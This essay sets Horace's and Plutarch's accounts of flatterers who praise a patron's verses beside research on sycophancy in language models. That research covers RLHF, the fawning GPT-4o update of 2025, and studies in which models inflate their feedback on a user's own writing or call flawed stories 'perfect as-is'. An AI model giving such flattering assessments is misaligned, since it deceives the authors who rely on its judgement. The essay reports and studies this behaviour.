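# Inflated Praise of an Author's Work: Ancient Flatterers and Language Models

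## What is inflated praise of an author's work?

Inflated praise of an author's work means telling the author that the work is better than it is. Greek and Roman writers described it as a habit of flatterers, who praised the verses and speeches of rich men in the hope of dinners and favours. Researchers now study similar behaviour in language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Since 2023 they have found that a model can assess a text more favourably when the user claims to have written it.

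In Horace's *Ars Poetica*, a letter in verse about how to write poetry, a wealthy Roman gives his guest a present or a good dinner and then reads him some of his own verses. The guest cries, "Lovely! Fine! Grand!" In the modern version, a user pastes a poem into a chat window, types "I wrote this" and asks what the assistant thinks.

OpenAI (2025) includes a similar case in its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its assistants should behave. A user asks for an opinion of "my haiku", a single line about a McDonald's order in a hotel room at half past ten at night. OpenAI rejects a reply that only compliments the poem (vivid, simple, evocative), faulting it for not mentioning that the poem departs from the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. Acceptable criticism can evidently differ little from flattery, since the approved reply is nearly as warm. It also calls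 the poem evocative, but it suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions the syllable count.

### Patrons, flatterers and frank friends

The wealthy man at the dinner is a patron, a person of means or power whose dependants received meals, gifts or legal help and owed him attendance and support. The benefits Horace mentions include a fine dinner, a guarantee for a poor man's debt and rescue from a lawsuit. He compares a rich poet to an auctioneer drawing a crowd, and says he would be amazed if such a man could tell a false friend from a true one. Roman authors commonly gave recitations, reading their work aloud to invited listeners, often before publication. That was a good time to learn of a fault, because an author could still destroy unpublished work but, as Horace warns, could not take it back once it was published. Listeners who depended on the author, however, were badly placed to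 tell him about faults.

Horace (65–8 BC) benefited from patronage. According to the poetry magazine Able Muse, he was a freedman's son who became a close friend of Virgil and received a farm near Tivoli as a gift. He wrote the *Ars Poetica* for a father and two sons of the aristocratic Piso family, and he addresses the elder son as someone who might one day write verse.

Plutarch, a Greek essayist and biographer, wrote about a century later, under the Roman Empire. His fullest treatment of the subject is *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend. He addressed it to Philopappus, a descendant of the kings of Commagene and a patron of art and literature. Frank Cole Babbitt, who translated the essay in 1927, notes that Plutarch was concerned with skilled flatterers of higher standing who win the confidence of great men, not with the hungry hangers-on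 of the rich.

A flatterer (*kolax* in Greek, *adulator* in Latin) praises in order to please, usually for gain, while passing as a friend or admirer. The pretence makes him hard to deal with, because an open exchange of compliments for dinner would be easy to recognise. Plutarch argues that the pretence succeeds because self-love makes the victim a poor judge of himself. Everyone is already his own greatest flatterer, so he readily accepts an outsider who confirms what he would like to believe. An author who asks for an opinion of his own poem is in this position.

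Ancient writers contrasted flattery with frankness (*parrhesia* in Greek), which meant open speech, including criticism for the hearer's good. Glad's *Introduction to Philodemus' On Frank Criticism* traces the word from democratic Athens, where it meant the right of every full citizen to speak his mind. Once kings and wealthy aristocrats controlled favours, writers on friendship worried less about equality and more about whether a dependant could be trusted. Frankness became a private virtue and a duty of friends whatever their rank, with flattery as its opposite. Plutarch considered it the chief mark of a true friend, though Glad points out that flatterers could imitate it too.

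### How an assistant learns what people like

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. To turn it into an assistant, developers ask people to read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to score any answer by predicting how well people would like it. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

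The scores in these steps reflect which answer about a user's poem people preferred, and no step directly establishes whether the poem is any good. If people tend to prefer the kinder answer, training pushes the assistant towards kindness. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) describe RLHF as optimising for human approval, which may differ from truth or helpfulness.

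In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become fawning. The company attributed this to overtraining the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. That signal had weakened other scores that had kept the behaviour in check. OpenAI restored an earlier version within days.

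Researchers call this behaviour in models sycophancy, meaning a tendency to seek the user's approval at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The dictionary definition includes a motive, since a sycophant praises the powerful insincerely out of self-interest. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, observe that most recent work has dropped this part of the meaning because experimenters can seldom observe intent. Calling an assistant sycophantic therefore describes a pattern in its output and leaves open whether anything in the system resembles a wish to please, whereas a Roman would hardly have counted as a flatterer without an aim.

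Batzner and colleagues object that researchers call answers "sycophantic", a word for human behavior, without measuring whether people perceive them that way. None of the studies they reviewed did so, and for such studies they recommend a plainer label, such as "agreeableness bias". Ye and colleagues cite a 2026 rating scale, built by Rehani and others, that partly fills this gap by having people score whole conversations for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

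### Praise is not agreement

OpenAI described the failed update as "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in Willison, 2025). These are two different faults, because agreement concerns what the user believes and praise of a work concerns how good the work is. A reader can tell a historian that her thesis is mistaken and still call her book a masterpiece, even if it isn't one. Another reader may share all her conclusions and find the prose unreadable.

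In an example from OpenAI, a user shows the assistant a definition of the electoral college and remarks that it seems "kind of bad". One rejected reply calls the definition great and declines to change it. OpenAI labels this reply sycophantic, although it contradicts the only opinion the user has expressed. The label seems to make sense only if sycophancy includes praise given without judgement as well as agreement.

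Glad reports that Philodemus, an Epicurean philosopher who taught in Italy in the first century BC, counted ready assent, praise and speaking in order to please among the marks of flattery. There is some experimental evidence that assent and praise are distinct in language models. Ye and colleagues cite Vennemeyer and others (2025), who located agreement with false claims and flattery of the user in separate directions of a model's internal activity, and could increase or decrease either without changing the other. Training a model to stand by correct answers therefore may not change how it praises a user's poems.

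Researchers measure praise in two ways. *Feedback sycophancy* is a change in a model's assessment of the same text because the user says they wrote it or like it. *Sycophantic praise* is praise greater than the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. A model that called every poem a triumph would show no feedback sycophancy, because its assessment would not change when a user said "I wrote this", but it would produce a great deal of sycophantic praise.

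### Where praise of writing sits in the research

Researchers have studied some forms of AI sycophancy more than others. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours in them by what the output responds to and how. The output can respond to the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (traits or emotions). It can do so explicitly, through overt agreement or praise, or implicitly, through framing, tone or omission. The table gives the number of papers that cover each combination; some papers cover several.

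| The output responds to the user's | Explicitly | Implicitly |
|---|---|---|
| verifiable claims | 44 | 11 |
| opinions, preferences and values | 30 | 16 |
| traits, such as ability or character | 12 | 1 |
| emotions | 11 | 5 |

The most studied behaviour, with 44 papers, is capitulation on facts, in which a model gives up a correct answer or endorses the user's wrong one. Inflated assessment of a user's writing falls under explicit praise of traits, which Ye and colleagues define to include praise of the user's reasoning and work. Twelve papers cover this category, but not all of them deal with writing, because it also includes compliments on a person's intelligence or character. Only one paper in the review covers the implicit counterpart, in which a model lowers its standards or adapts its feedback to its assumptions about the user's competence.

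Praising a poem is not quite the same as praising a trait of the poet, and a good critic keeps the two apart. Ye and colleagues assign the usual test, in which the user says "I wrote this" or "I really like this" before asking for feedback, to two categories: explicit praise of traits and explicit agreement with an opinion. Using both categories makes sense because a user who likes a poem has expressed an opinion that the model can echo. If the user says only that they wrote it, there is no opinion to echo, so a kinder verdict looks more like a compliment to the person.

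### What experts count as sycophantic

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, each of whom had at least one paper on sycophancy or a related topic, and 47 of whom had written papers in the review. The respondents rated 24 descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all of them (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less on what it is.

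"Unwarranted praise directed at the user" received a mean of 1.74, the fourth-highest of the 24. The highest mean, 2.13, was for abandoning a correct position when the user pushes back. Two subtler behaviours, leaving out feedback that could hurt the user's feelings and using deferential language, scored only 0.39 and 0.21, both close to neutral. Subtlety didn't lower the score in the same way for behaviour towards the user's opinions, where selecting information to support the user's view scored 1.75. So the experts were fairly sure about a model that hides the evidence against a user's opinion, but much less sure about one that hides the weaknesses of a user's poem.

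Part of this contrast may come from the wording. "Unwarranted" already implies that the praise is undeserved, whereas the item about omitted feedback doesn't specify whether the feedback was important or trivial. Some experts may have pictured a model hiding a serious flaw, and others a model tactfully ignoring a misplaced comma. Ratings for that item were more scattered than those for unwarranted praise (a standard deviation of 1.67 against 1.35), which suggests disagreement among experts more than a settled judgement that silence is harmless. Individual experts disagreed considerably across the whole survey. When Ye and colleagues treated all negative ratings as neutral, the finding that explicitness matters more for person-directed behaviour also weakened enough that chance could explain it.

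The disagreement matters for anyone who asks a language model to read a manuscript. Leaving out criticism can mislead an author as much as a false compliment, and it is harder to notice. Ye and colleagues conclude that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, clearly addresses implicit sycophancy in its published rules. The haiku is at least a partial exception, because OpenAI faults a reply there for what it leaves out.

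### The word "sycophant"

The modern term is a poor guide to the ancient evidence, because in classical Athens a *sykophantes* was an accuser. The city had no police force to investigate crimes and few public prosecutors, so private citizens brought most cases, and the word was a term of abuse for those who brought unjustified ones. It literally means something like "fig-shower". The popular explanation, which Batzner and colleagues repeat in outline, is that the first sycophants informed on people who broke an Athenian ban on exporting figs. Plutarch is the source for the ban, but World Wide Words' *Sycophant* reports that modern scholars reject this derivation for lack of evidence. The Oxford English Dictionary, as quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, says the story "cannot be substantiated".

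English borrowed *sycophant* in the sixteenth century, at first with something like its old meaning. The dictionary has an example from 1537 in the sense of informer or slanderer. The sense of a servile flatterer appears at about the same time as the English version of the fig story, which dates from 1579. The older sense largely died out after the seventeenth century, though Languagehat's *Sycophant* notes that French still has it. In Greek literature, sycophants are malicious litigants. The Greek word for a flatterer, such as a man who admires his host's verses over dinner, is *kolax*, which appears in the Greek title of Plutarch's essay.

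## How did Roman flatterers praise a patron's verses and speeches?

Near the end of the *Ars Poetica* (lines 419–437), Horace describes a guest who admires his host's verses. He has just mocked people who think it enough to say that they compose marvellous poems, and he now turns to poets rich enough to have others say it for them. Laird, in *The Ars Poetica*, reports general agreement that the poem dates from around 10 BC, when Horace was in his fifties and had long dined with rich men.

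### Nineteen lines of Horace

Horace first compares the rich poet to an auctioneer. The comparison is slightly inexact, because an auctioneer's crowd pays him, whereas the poet's crowd expects to gain. Perhaps the joke is that nobody would take the poet's verses unless he paid them to. Horace calls the guests *adsentatores*, people who assent, although in the following lines they praise.

Horace then lists what the poet can offer. The first favour is a dinner, though a note to the prose translation on Perseus records a disagreement over whether one word (*unctum*) means a rich dish or a guest. The other two are larger, since a poor man may feel obliged for years to a poet who has guaranteed his debt or got him out of a lawsuit. Horace's verb for telling true friends from false, *internoscere*, is also the verb in the Latin title of Plutarch's essay on flatterers.

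Poets are also advised not to bring someone to hear their verses while he is "full of joy" over a present they have given him or mean to give him. Even the expectation of a gift is apparently enough to inflate his praise.

Horace's guest then shouts *pulchre, bene, recte* ("beautifully, well, rightly"), turns pale, sheds tears from his friendly eyes, jumps up and beats the ground with his foot. None of the three adverbs refers to anything in the poem, so he could have chosen them before hearing it. A host will tend to trust the pallor and tears more, because most people cannot produce them at will. In Kline's translation, the guest has to "force" the tears out.

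Horace compares the flatterer to mourners hired for a funeral, who say and do almost more than people who are really grieving. The *derisor*, he says, shows more feeling than the man who sincerely admires the poem. Kline translates this word as "hypocrite" and the Perseus version has "sham admirer", but it means a mocker, so the poet's loudest supporter may already be laughing at him.

Horace's last example is kings, who are said to ply a man with cup after cup when they want to find out whether he deserves their friendship. The method makes sense, because a drunk man finds it hard to keep up a pretence. Horace doesn't say what a poet could use in place of wine, only that the poet should not be taken in by minds hidden under a fox's skin. In the Latin text that Kline prints, this is a prediction (they "will never deceive you"), which both translators turn into a warning. Horace goes straight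 on to Quintilius, a critic who told his friends to rewrite, so Horace may have thought that the best test was a listener's readiness to ask for changes.

### What a dinner does to a verdict

These lines suggest that a listener's debt makes his verdict unreliable, and that an excessive display is a sign of insincerity. The first claim is much stronger. It doesn't require the listener to lie, because a man delighted with a new cloak may sincerely think better of the poem for an hour or so. Horace's remedy is to ask for an opinion at another time. That might work after an occasional present, but hardly for people who depended on the host all year.

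Other writers also connected food with applause. Persius, a satirist of Nero's time, describes a patron who serves hot sow's udder, gives away a worn cloak and then asks for the truth. In a two-line poem in *Epigrams Book VI*, published around AD 90, Martial tells a certain Pomponius that when his crowd of attendants applauds so loudly, the eloquence belongs to his banquet. Pomponius may have spoken very well, but he could not learn that from an audience that would have applauded anyway.

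Martial also flattered patrons himself. In the same book he describes asking "Jupiter", meaning the emperor Domitian, for a few thousand sesterces, and admires the kindly and placid face with which the god read the request. The poem is itself a request for money. In another poem he compliments Regulus, a leading advocate, by describing how his son, not yet three, delights in the applause and the packed crowd around his father in court. None of this makes the joke about Pomponius untrue, and Martial probably knew better than most people what patrons gave in return for praise.

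The speaker of Juvenal's third satire, written early in the next century, is leaving Rome because he cannot flatter. In the Utah State University translation, he says he cannot lie, or praise a bad book and ask for it. Asking for the book was evidently part of the compliment. Later, in the version published by Fordham University, he rails at Greek immigrants as expert flatterers who will praise the talk of an illiterate friend or the beauty of a deformed one. They praise the quality the friend lacks because that is where he would most like reassurance.

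This speaker is biased against the Greeks. He resents newcomers who get better couches at dinner than a man who breathed the air of the Aventine as a baby. A few lines later, he concedes that Romans can offer the same praise, but says only the Greeks are believed. He is complaining partly because he has lost to them, so we can't safely infer from his complaint that Greeks flattered more than Romans did.

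Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century AD, portrays the flatterer as an employee. His essay on salaried posts warns educated men against joining a rich household. If the master writes poetry or history and recites it over dinner, the scholar must burst himself with praise and keep finding new ways to express it. Such posts existed outside satire. T. G. Tucker's introduction to his *Selected Essays of Plutarch* (1913) describes grandees with intellectual tastes who kept a salaried philosopher as a kind of domestic monitor. If that was the job, Lucian's picture is bitter, because the man hired to correct his employer ends up applauding him.

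### Applause at three denarii a head

Flatterers of orators could be even more businesslike. In a letter to his friend Maximus (2.14), Pliny the Younger, a senator and advocate, complains about the centumviral court. The court dealt mostly with inheritance cases of public interest, according to Houston and Bailly's *Pliny II.14*. *II.xiv.6*, a University of Cambridge database entry on the Greek word Pliny uses for the leader of the applause, dates the letter to either before January 98 or after October 100.

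Pliny describes how a contractor meets the hired listeners in the middle of the courthouse and hands out their money as openly as a host hands out food in a dining room. They then move on to the next trial for a similar fee. Two of Pliny's own slaves, boys of about fourteen or fifteen whose job was to remind him of people's names, had gone off the day before he wrote to applaud for three denarii each. The cheering starts when the leader gives a signal, which Pliny says is necessary because the audience do not understand the speeches and mostly do not listen to them.

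The translation on Roman Letters explains that people called the hired applauders "Sophocleses", after the cry of *sophos* ("bravo") and the tragedian Sophocles, and in Latin *Laudiceni*, from *laus* (praise) and *cena* (dinner). Pliny remarks sourly that their fee is what it costs to be *disertissimus*, "most eloquent". Martial calls Pomponius's banquet *diserta*, "eloquent".

Pliny had heard from his teacher Quintilian how the custom began. An advocate named Larcius Licinus was the first to collect an audience, though he invited people without paying them. One day Domitius Afer, a slow and weighty speaker, was pleading in the same building when an uproar from a neighbouring court interrupted him. He stopped, waited for silence and began again, but it happened twice more. When he learned that the speaker was Licinus, he abandoned his case and told the judges that this was the death of their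 profession. Houston and Bailly give 59 as the year of Afer's death, so organised cheering was at least some forty years old when Pliny complained of it, and by then audiences were being paid.

Davis's introduction to a translation of Pliny's letter suggests why young advocates would pay for a reputation for eloquence. Political freedom had shrunk under the emperors, and apart from the army, the courts were practically the only place where a young man of good family could distinguish himself in public.

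This differs from Horace's dinner because the advocate knows what he has paid for, and nobody needs to pass as his friend. The applause can hardly deceive him, unless he is very vain. If it deceives anyone, it is the bystanders, the judges or the people who might bring him their next case. Pliny says that the practice was growing worse every day, even though it was done openly and everyone had a rude name for it.

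Pliny says that anyone passing through the courthouse can identify the worst speaker without stopping to listen, because he gets the most applause. This is a good joke about hired audiences, but it would hold as a rule only if bad speakers bought much more applause than good ones earned, and Pliny did not apply it to himself. In another letter (4.16, also in Roman Letters), he is delighted by the crowd at one of his own speeches, where a fashionable young man had his tunic torn in the crush and stood for seven hours in just his toga. That is better evidence of a listener's interest than a cheer, since someone hired for three denarii would be unlikely to stand that long.

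Pliny also had his own interests in the matter. He was an established advocate writing about young rivals, whom he dismisses as nobodies, and Houston and Bailly point out the irony that he did not come from a distinguished family himself. He says elsewhere that Regulus, a man he detested and whose crowds Martial had admired, used to round up his own listeners.

### Are loud admirers insincere?

An earlier passage of the *Ars Poetica* (99–103) complicates Horace's second claim. There he requires poems to lead the listener's feelings wherever they wish, and says that people weep when they see others weep. Someone who weeps at a moving tragedy is therefore responding as a good poet intends. Tears are evidence of flattery only to the extent that flatterers weep more readily than admirers do, and the difference should be widest when the verses are dull. But the author is the person least able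 to tell whether they are dull, so Horace's sign would be more useful to another guest than to the host who needs it.

Some undeserved praise is sincere. Horace complains that earlier generations admired the metre and jokes of the comic playwright Plautus too patiently, if not stupidly (270–272). Plautus's later admirers liked him more than Horace thought they should, but they could not have hoped for a reward from him, since he had been dead for well over a century when Horace wrote.

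Plutarch allows that loud praise is not always flattery in *De recta ratione audiendi*, an essay on listening to lectures (translated by Babbitt, 1927). He describes a listener who exclaims at every word and earns the name of a dissembler, a flatterer or a boor. The first two are pretending, but the boor may be sincere and merely lack judgement. Plutarch adds that such listeners startle their neighbours into joining in against their own opinion, because they are ashamed not to. Some of the noise in a lecture hall could thus come from people who neither admired the speaker nor wanted anything from him.

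Gellius's *Noctes Atticae*, a miscellany that Rolfe translated in 1927, reports the view of Musonius, a Stoic philosopher of the first century AD. Musonius held that when a philosopher's audience shouts, gestures and pours out stock phrases of praise, everyone is wasting their time, as if at a flute recital. He thought that a person who is really listening shudders, feels secret shame, rejoices or wonders, and that his face shows it. He granted that loud applause is compatible with admiration, but he held that the greatest admiration produces silence. He gave the example of Homer's Phaeacians, who sit speechless when Odysseus finishes the story of his travels.

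He was talking about philosophy, which limits how far this applies. A philosopher's listeners were supposed to be thinking about their own faults, which left little attention for clapping, but a comic poem or a courtroom triumph may well deserve a shout. Silent attention is also easy to fake. Plutarch describes a second tiresome listener, who never moves his brow or speaks because he hopes to seem profound, and who guards his praise as though it were money. Pliny complains in one letter (6.17) about two or three clever men who sat through a friend's reading like deaf-mutes, without even moving their lips. So a poet in Rome could get too little praise as well as too much, probably depending on what his listeners owed him.

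Pliny thought that an experienced reader could tell listeners' real judgement from polite assent. In a passage quoted in Biblical Performance Criticism's *Pliny on Audience Responses* (2011), he lists expressions, glances, nods, applause, murmurs and silence as signs that clearly separate the two. Considering several signs is more sensible than relying on volume alone, but the only evidence that Pliny read them correctly is his own confidence, and a vain dinner host could have been just as confident.

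### From "Good!" to "Divine!"

Plutarch also wrote that Plato, Socrates and their friends had been content to call out "Good!" or "Right!" at a speech they liked, but listeners in his own day shouted "Divine!", "Inspired!" and "Unapproachable!" Some even added an oath, as if giving evidence in court. He thought this insulted the speakers by implying that they wanted such extravagant praise.

The plain words Plutarch approves of are nearly the same as those used by Horace's flatterer about a century earlier. That flatterer, a rich man's guest, praised his host outrageously with *bene* ("well") and *recte* ("rightly"), weeping and stamping as he did so. Words of praise cannot be sorted into honest and dishonest ones, because what they convey depends heavily on what everybody else is shouting. Where the usual cry is "Divine!", a listener who calls a lecture good will sound disappointed, so even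 a sincere admirer has to shout something grander to be understood.

The idea that praise had grown more extravagant by Plutarch's time is an inference from his complaint. But in the same chapter he scolds Epicurus, who lived some four centuries earlier, for saying that his friends' letters made him break into a hullabaloo, so extravagant praise was not new. Moralists of every period have thought the manners of their own day worse than those of the past, and Plutarch gives no evidence for the change except his own impression.

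His other objection, which does not depend on any decline, is that people were praising speeches in the wrong terms. They shouted "Smart!" at philosophers and "Flowery!" at old men, applying terms from rhetoric-school exercises to a quite different kind of speech. He compares this to crowning an athlete with lilies. Such praise no longer described anything, and passers-by who heard the din could not tell whether a philosopher was speaking or a dancer performing.

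Plutarch did not want listeners to be stingy with praise, however. He believed that every speaker offers something to commend, whether an original thought, the choice of subject or the arrangement. He recalls that Plato could not praise the content of a speech by Lysias and condemned its structure as disorderly, but did praise its style and the clear turning of each word. Such a compliment is both kind and informative, since Lysias could have learned from it which parts of the speech had failed.

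### How far can satire be trusted?

Historians once took these authors more or less at their word. *Extracts from Martial*, an 1884 textbook for students in Edinburgh and Glasgow, says in its preface that Martial describes the whole life of Rome as he knew it, in more detail than any other ancient author does in the same space. Tucker wrote in 1913 that Plutarch's essays and Pliny's letters together give a fairly complete picture of the sounder part of society around AD 100.

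More recent scholars pay closer attention to the writing. *Cenas de pobres, cenas de ricos* (Lejavitzer, 2025), on rich and poor dinners in Martial, treats the poet's contrasts between foods as metaphors for the honesty, equality and friendship he longed for. *Intertextuality in Pliny's Epistles* (2023) stresses the artistry of the letters and Pliny's use of other authors and genres. Laird finds the *Ars Poetica* full of mischievous wordplay, and considers it more a guide to judgement for readers and audiences than the manual for writers it pretends to be. On that view, Horace includes the weeping guest partly to teach the rest of the audience to recognise such flatterers.

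Satire is still reasonably good evidence that a type of behaviour was familiar, because a joke about paid admirers would fall flat with people who had never met one. Horace's first readers had likely met many. Laird notes that an ancient commentator seems to identify the poem's main addressee as the son of the Piso who was patron to the philosopher Philodemus, though the identification may be wrong. But satire is poor evidence of how common the behaviour was, because an exaggerated case is funnier than an ordinary one and a satirist has no reason to mention a guest who gave a fair opinion.

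Moral advice has a different bias. Plutarch would not have warned Nicander about something that never happened, but people who give advice tend to describe the worst cases, and they can repeat a warning from older books after the habit has ended. He and Musonius both compare noisy philosophy audiences to a flute-player's audience. Each may have seen such audiences himself, or both may have learned the comparison elsewhere.

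Pliny's letter on the courts is the strongest evidence, because he names a place, a price and a method, and says that two members of his own household took the money. But he polished the letter for publication, and his "yesterday" may not be literal. No known ancient source records what a guest who owed the author money and a stranger who did not each said about the same verses.

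## How did Plutarch tell false praise of writing from a friend's opinion?

Plutarch's essay on flatterers and friends contains several tests that an author could try on a listener. He preferred methods that didn't rely on wine, which, according to Horace, kings used to find out whether a man deserved their friendship. Chapters 1 to 24 of Plutarch's essay deal with recognising a flatterer, and the rest with frankness between friends. Sunčič (2007), in *Svoboda govora in prilizovanje v Plutarhovem Kako razlikovati prilizovalca od prijatelja*, compares the essay to a workbook of psychological exercises.

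### A flatterer who behaves like a friend

Comic poets such as Eupolis and Menander had written flatterers into their plays centuries before Plutarch, and Sunčič notes that Cicero treated the comparison of flatterer and friend as a stock theme of rhetoric. Plutarch thinks the comic type, who starts talking as soon as the water comes round for washing hands before dinner, gives himself away after one dish and a glass of wine. The flatterer he warns against (chapter 4) is usually sober and always busy, never checks the sundial to see if dinner is near, and would deny that he flatters anyone.

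In chapter 2, Plutarch says that flatterers attach themselves to ambitious, honest and promising people, and he compares them to worms that bore into sweet-scented wood. A poet with some talent may therefore be in more danger than a hopeless one, since he has more reason to believe a compliment.

Praise alone doesn't identify a flatterer, because friends praise too. Plutarch thinks they should do so readily, since people take criticism better from someone who is glad to praise and seems to blame only when he must. He compares the difficulty of telling flatterers from friends to sifting wild seeds out of wheat when the two are the same size. A fine sieve keeps both, and a coarse one lets both through. Any test for flattery can likewise accept a flatterer or reject an honest admirer.

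Self-love makes false praise harder to detect, because an author who overrates his own work cannot use his own judgment to check a flatterer's. Sunčič reports that the philosopher Michel Foucault, lecturing at Berkeley in 1983, read frankness in Plutarch's essay as a defence against self-love and ignored the flatterer. That reading leaves out most of the essay, but it fits the first chapter, where the victim deceives himself before anyone else does. Such an author would overrate his poem even without flatterers. Most of Plutarch's tests would still work for him, however, because they depend on how the critic behaves and do not require the author to judge the poem.

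### Rough paper and a careless copyist

People regard frankness as the language of friendship, so a clever flatterer imitates it too. Plutarch compares him to a cook who adds something bitter to keep a sweet dish from cloying (chapter 5). In chapter 17 he likens this false frankness to the club that a sham Heracles carries in a comedy by Menander, which looks heavy but is hollow, and to a cushion that seems to support the head and then gives way.

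The flatterer first pretends to be severe. He is rough with his own servants, pounces on the mistakes of his relatives and refuses to admire outsiders. Once he is known for speaking his mind, he criticizes trifles. He fiercely attacks a man for badly placed furniture, a poor haircut or a neglected dog, but says nothing when the same man insults his own wife and squanders his money.

Plutarch's flatterer criticizes trivial things and avoids judging the work itself. If someone asks him to look over a wretched piece of writing, he complains that the paper is rough and the copyist was terribly careless. After hearing a vulgar and ridiculous speaker, he says nothing about the speech but scolds the man for ruining his throat with cold water.

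These complaints may well be true, which is part of what makes them useful to the flatterer. They don't offend the author, because they blame the papermaker and the copyist, and concern for his throat suggests that his voice is worth protecting. They also reassure him about his verses in a way that simple praise does not, because he will assume that a critic so strict about paper would have mentioned any faults in the writing.

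Plutarch's historical example is a King Ptolemy of Egypt, probably Ptolemy Euergetes II, who reigned in the second century BC and posed as a lover of learning. His companions would argue with him until midnight about an obscure word, a line of verse or a point of history, but none of them opposed his cruelty and violence. The literary disagreements were trivial by comparison, but they may have been sincere, and they could have led the king to believe that his companions thought independently. Plutarch compares such people to someone who uses a surgeon's lancet to cut the hair and nails of a patient with tumours.

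A friend may also offer only minor criticism, because someone who reads the final copy of a good poem ought to mention the copyist's mistakes and may have nothing else to report. The complaint about the paper reveals a flatterer only because Plutarch has already told us that the writing is wretched. The author in the story doesn't know that, so he could hardly use this sign unless someone else told him what the largest fault was.

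### Do language models criticise the surface and spare the argument?

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by putting a fault into the text themselves. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) damaged each of 326 short stories in three ways. They deleted a sentence, swapped two neighbouring sentences, or translated the story into German and back ten times. They then asked eight models for feedback on the damaged and original versions.

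The models' suggestions were mostly specific and correct, but the models often missed the biggest problem and commented on smaller ones. They also often made positive comments about stories that still had serious faults. Every prompt told the model to write that the text was "perfect as-is" if it found nothing wrong. GPT-4 used this phrase in a quarter of its replies, and about three in five of those replies were about damaged stories. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best record, but it was still wrong nearly half the times it used the phrase. Only a quarter of the stories were intact, so a model using the phrase at random would have been wrong three times in four.

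Some of the missed flaws in this count may be minor, since a very short story can survive the loss of a sentence. Human judges also disagreed about whether the stories a model had called perfect really were. Their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The models are now old, and current ones may do better.

Studies of scientific peer review come closer to Plutarch's distinction between the writing and the paper it is written on. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) altered 508 papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference and had GPT-4o review them. When they removed essential details of the method, the presentation score fell significantly but the soundness score did not. They conclude that the model treated a flaw in the science as a flaw in the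 writing.

That sounds very like blaming the copyist, but the drops in score were tiny. The presentation score, on a scale from 1 to 4, fell by an average that rounds to 0.00, and the overall rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell by 0.07. The scores also hardly changed when Li and colleagues added typing errors and disorganised the text. GPT-4o gave nearly the same marks whatever they did to the paper, which is a different failing from criticising the presentation while ignoring the argument, and perhaps a worse one.

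Other work also finds that models are weak at judging arguments. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) altered the research logic of nearly 150 full papers and reached the conclusion in its title. A survey, *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), reports that models have trouble with deeper theoretical flaws and overstated conclusions. Models often accept an author's claims without checking them, and when asked for a paper's strengths, they may only summarise it.

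There is much less evidence that models dwell on surface features. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on education, reports that ChatGPT's comments on technical writing tended to encourage surface-level revisions. This finding comes from one qualitative study and describes what the feedback led students to do, which may not match what most of the comments were about.

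Several studies of the comments themselves point the other way. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found that the models often criticized a student's approach, but that correcting errors was the rarest element of their feedback, and GPT-4o never did it. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that brief corrections such as "comma after to" were more typical of human comments on essays than of a model's. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that in peer review, models generally pay relatively less attention than people to how clearly a paper communicates, and the Gemini models concentrate on weaknesses of method. Human reviewers are harder on a lack of novelty. *Beyond Imitation* suggests that the models' narrow instructions may explain their leniency on this point, which could otherwise be taken for tact.

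Models readily discuss content and method but still miss serious faults, so they do not seem to behave like Plutarch's flatterer, who criticizes the paper instead of the writing on it. Both may mislead an author equally, but the flatterer knows that the writing is wretched, while a model that doesn't mention a missing sentence may have failed to detect the gap. Researchers could test this by showing a model the same damaged story with and without the words "I wrote this" and counting how often it mentioned the damage each time. If the model pointed out the fault in a stranger's story but not in the user's own, failure to detect it would be a poor explanation. No published study appears to have done this.

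### Praise without compliments

Plutarch's flatterer can flatter a patron without discussing the patron's work. If he notices that a man lays claim to literary skill, he brings the man writings of his own and asks him to read and correct them (chapter 14). Babbitt's translation has "skill in letters", while an older English version, *How One May Discern A Flatterer From A Friend*, has "experience in oratory". The method would work on a poet or an advocate. Asking for corrections treats the man as an authority and gives him no compliment to suspect.

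According to Plutarch, accomplished flatterers use this trick on people who pride themselves on being blunt and wanting no excessive praise. He warns that it is harder to guard against than open compliments, and compares it to what King Mithridates' companions did. The king fancied himself a doctor, so they let him operate on them and cauterise them, and he took their confidence as proof of his skill. Such a compliment is hard to discount because giving it means undergoing surgery.

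A flatterer can also praise the patron by ranking himself lower. In chapter 10 he says, "I am a natural born poet", and adds that his own verse is not at all bad, but that the thunder belongs to Zeus, meaning the patron. He admits the patron is superior only in good qualities. If the patron is bad-tempered or superstitious, the flatterer claims to be worse. He may also pass on admiration he says he heard from strangers in the market (chapter 13), which makes him look like only a messenger.

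In chapter 15 Plutarch describes flattery that needs no words. One man takes a front seat at the theatre so that he can give it up when someone rich arrives. Another stops in the middle of a speech to the assembly because a wealthy man wants to speak. Plutarch thinks that, by giving way, these men tell the rich man he is more intelligent than they are far more effectively than they could with loud applause.

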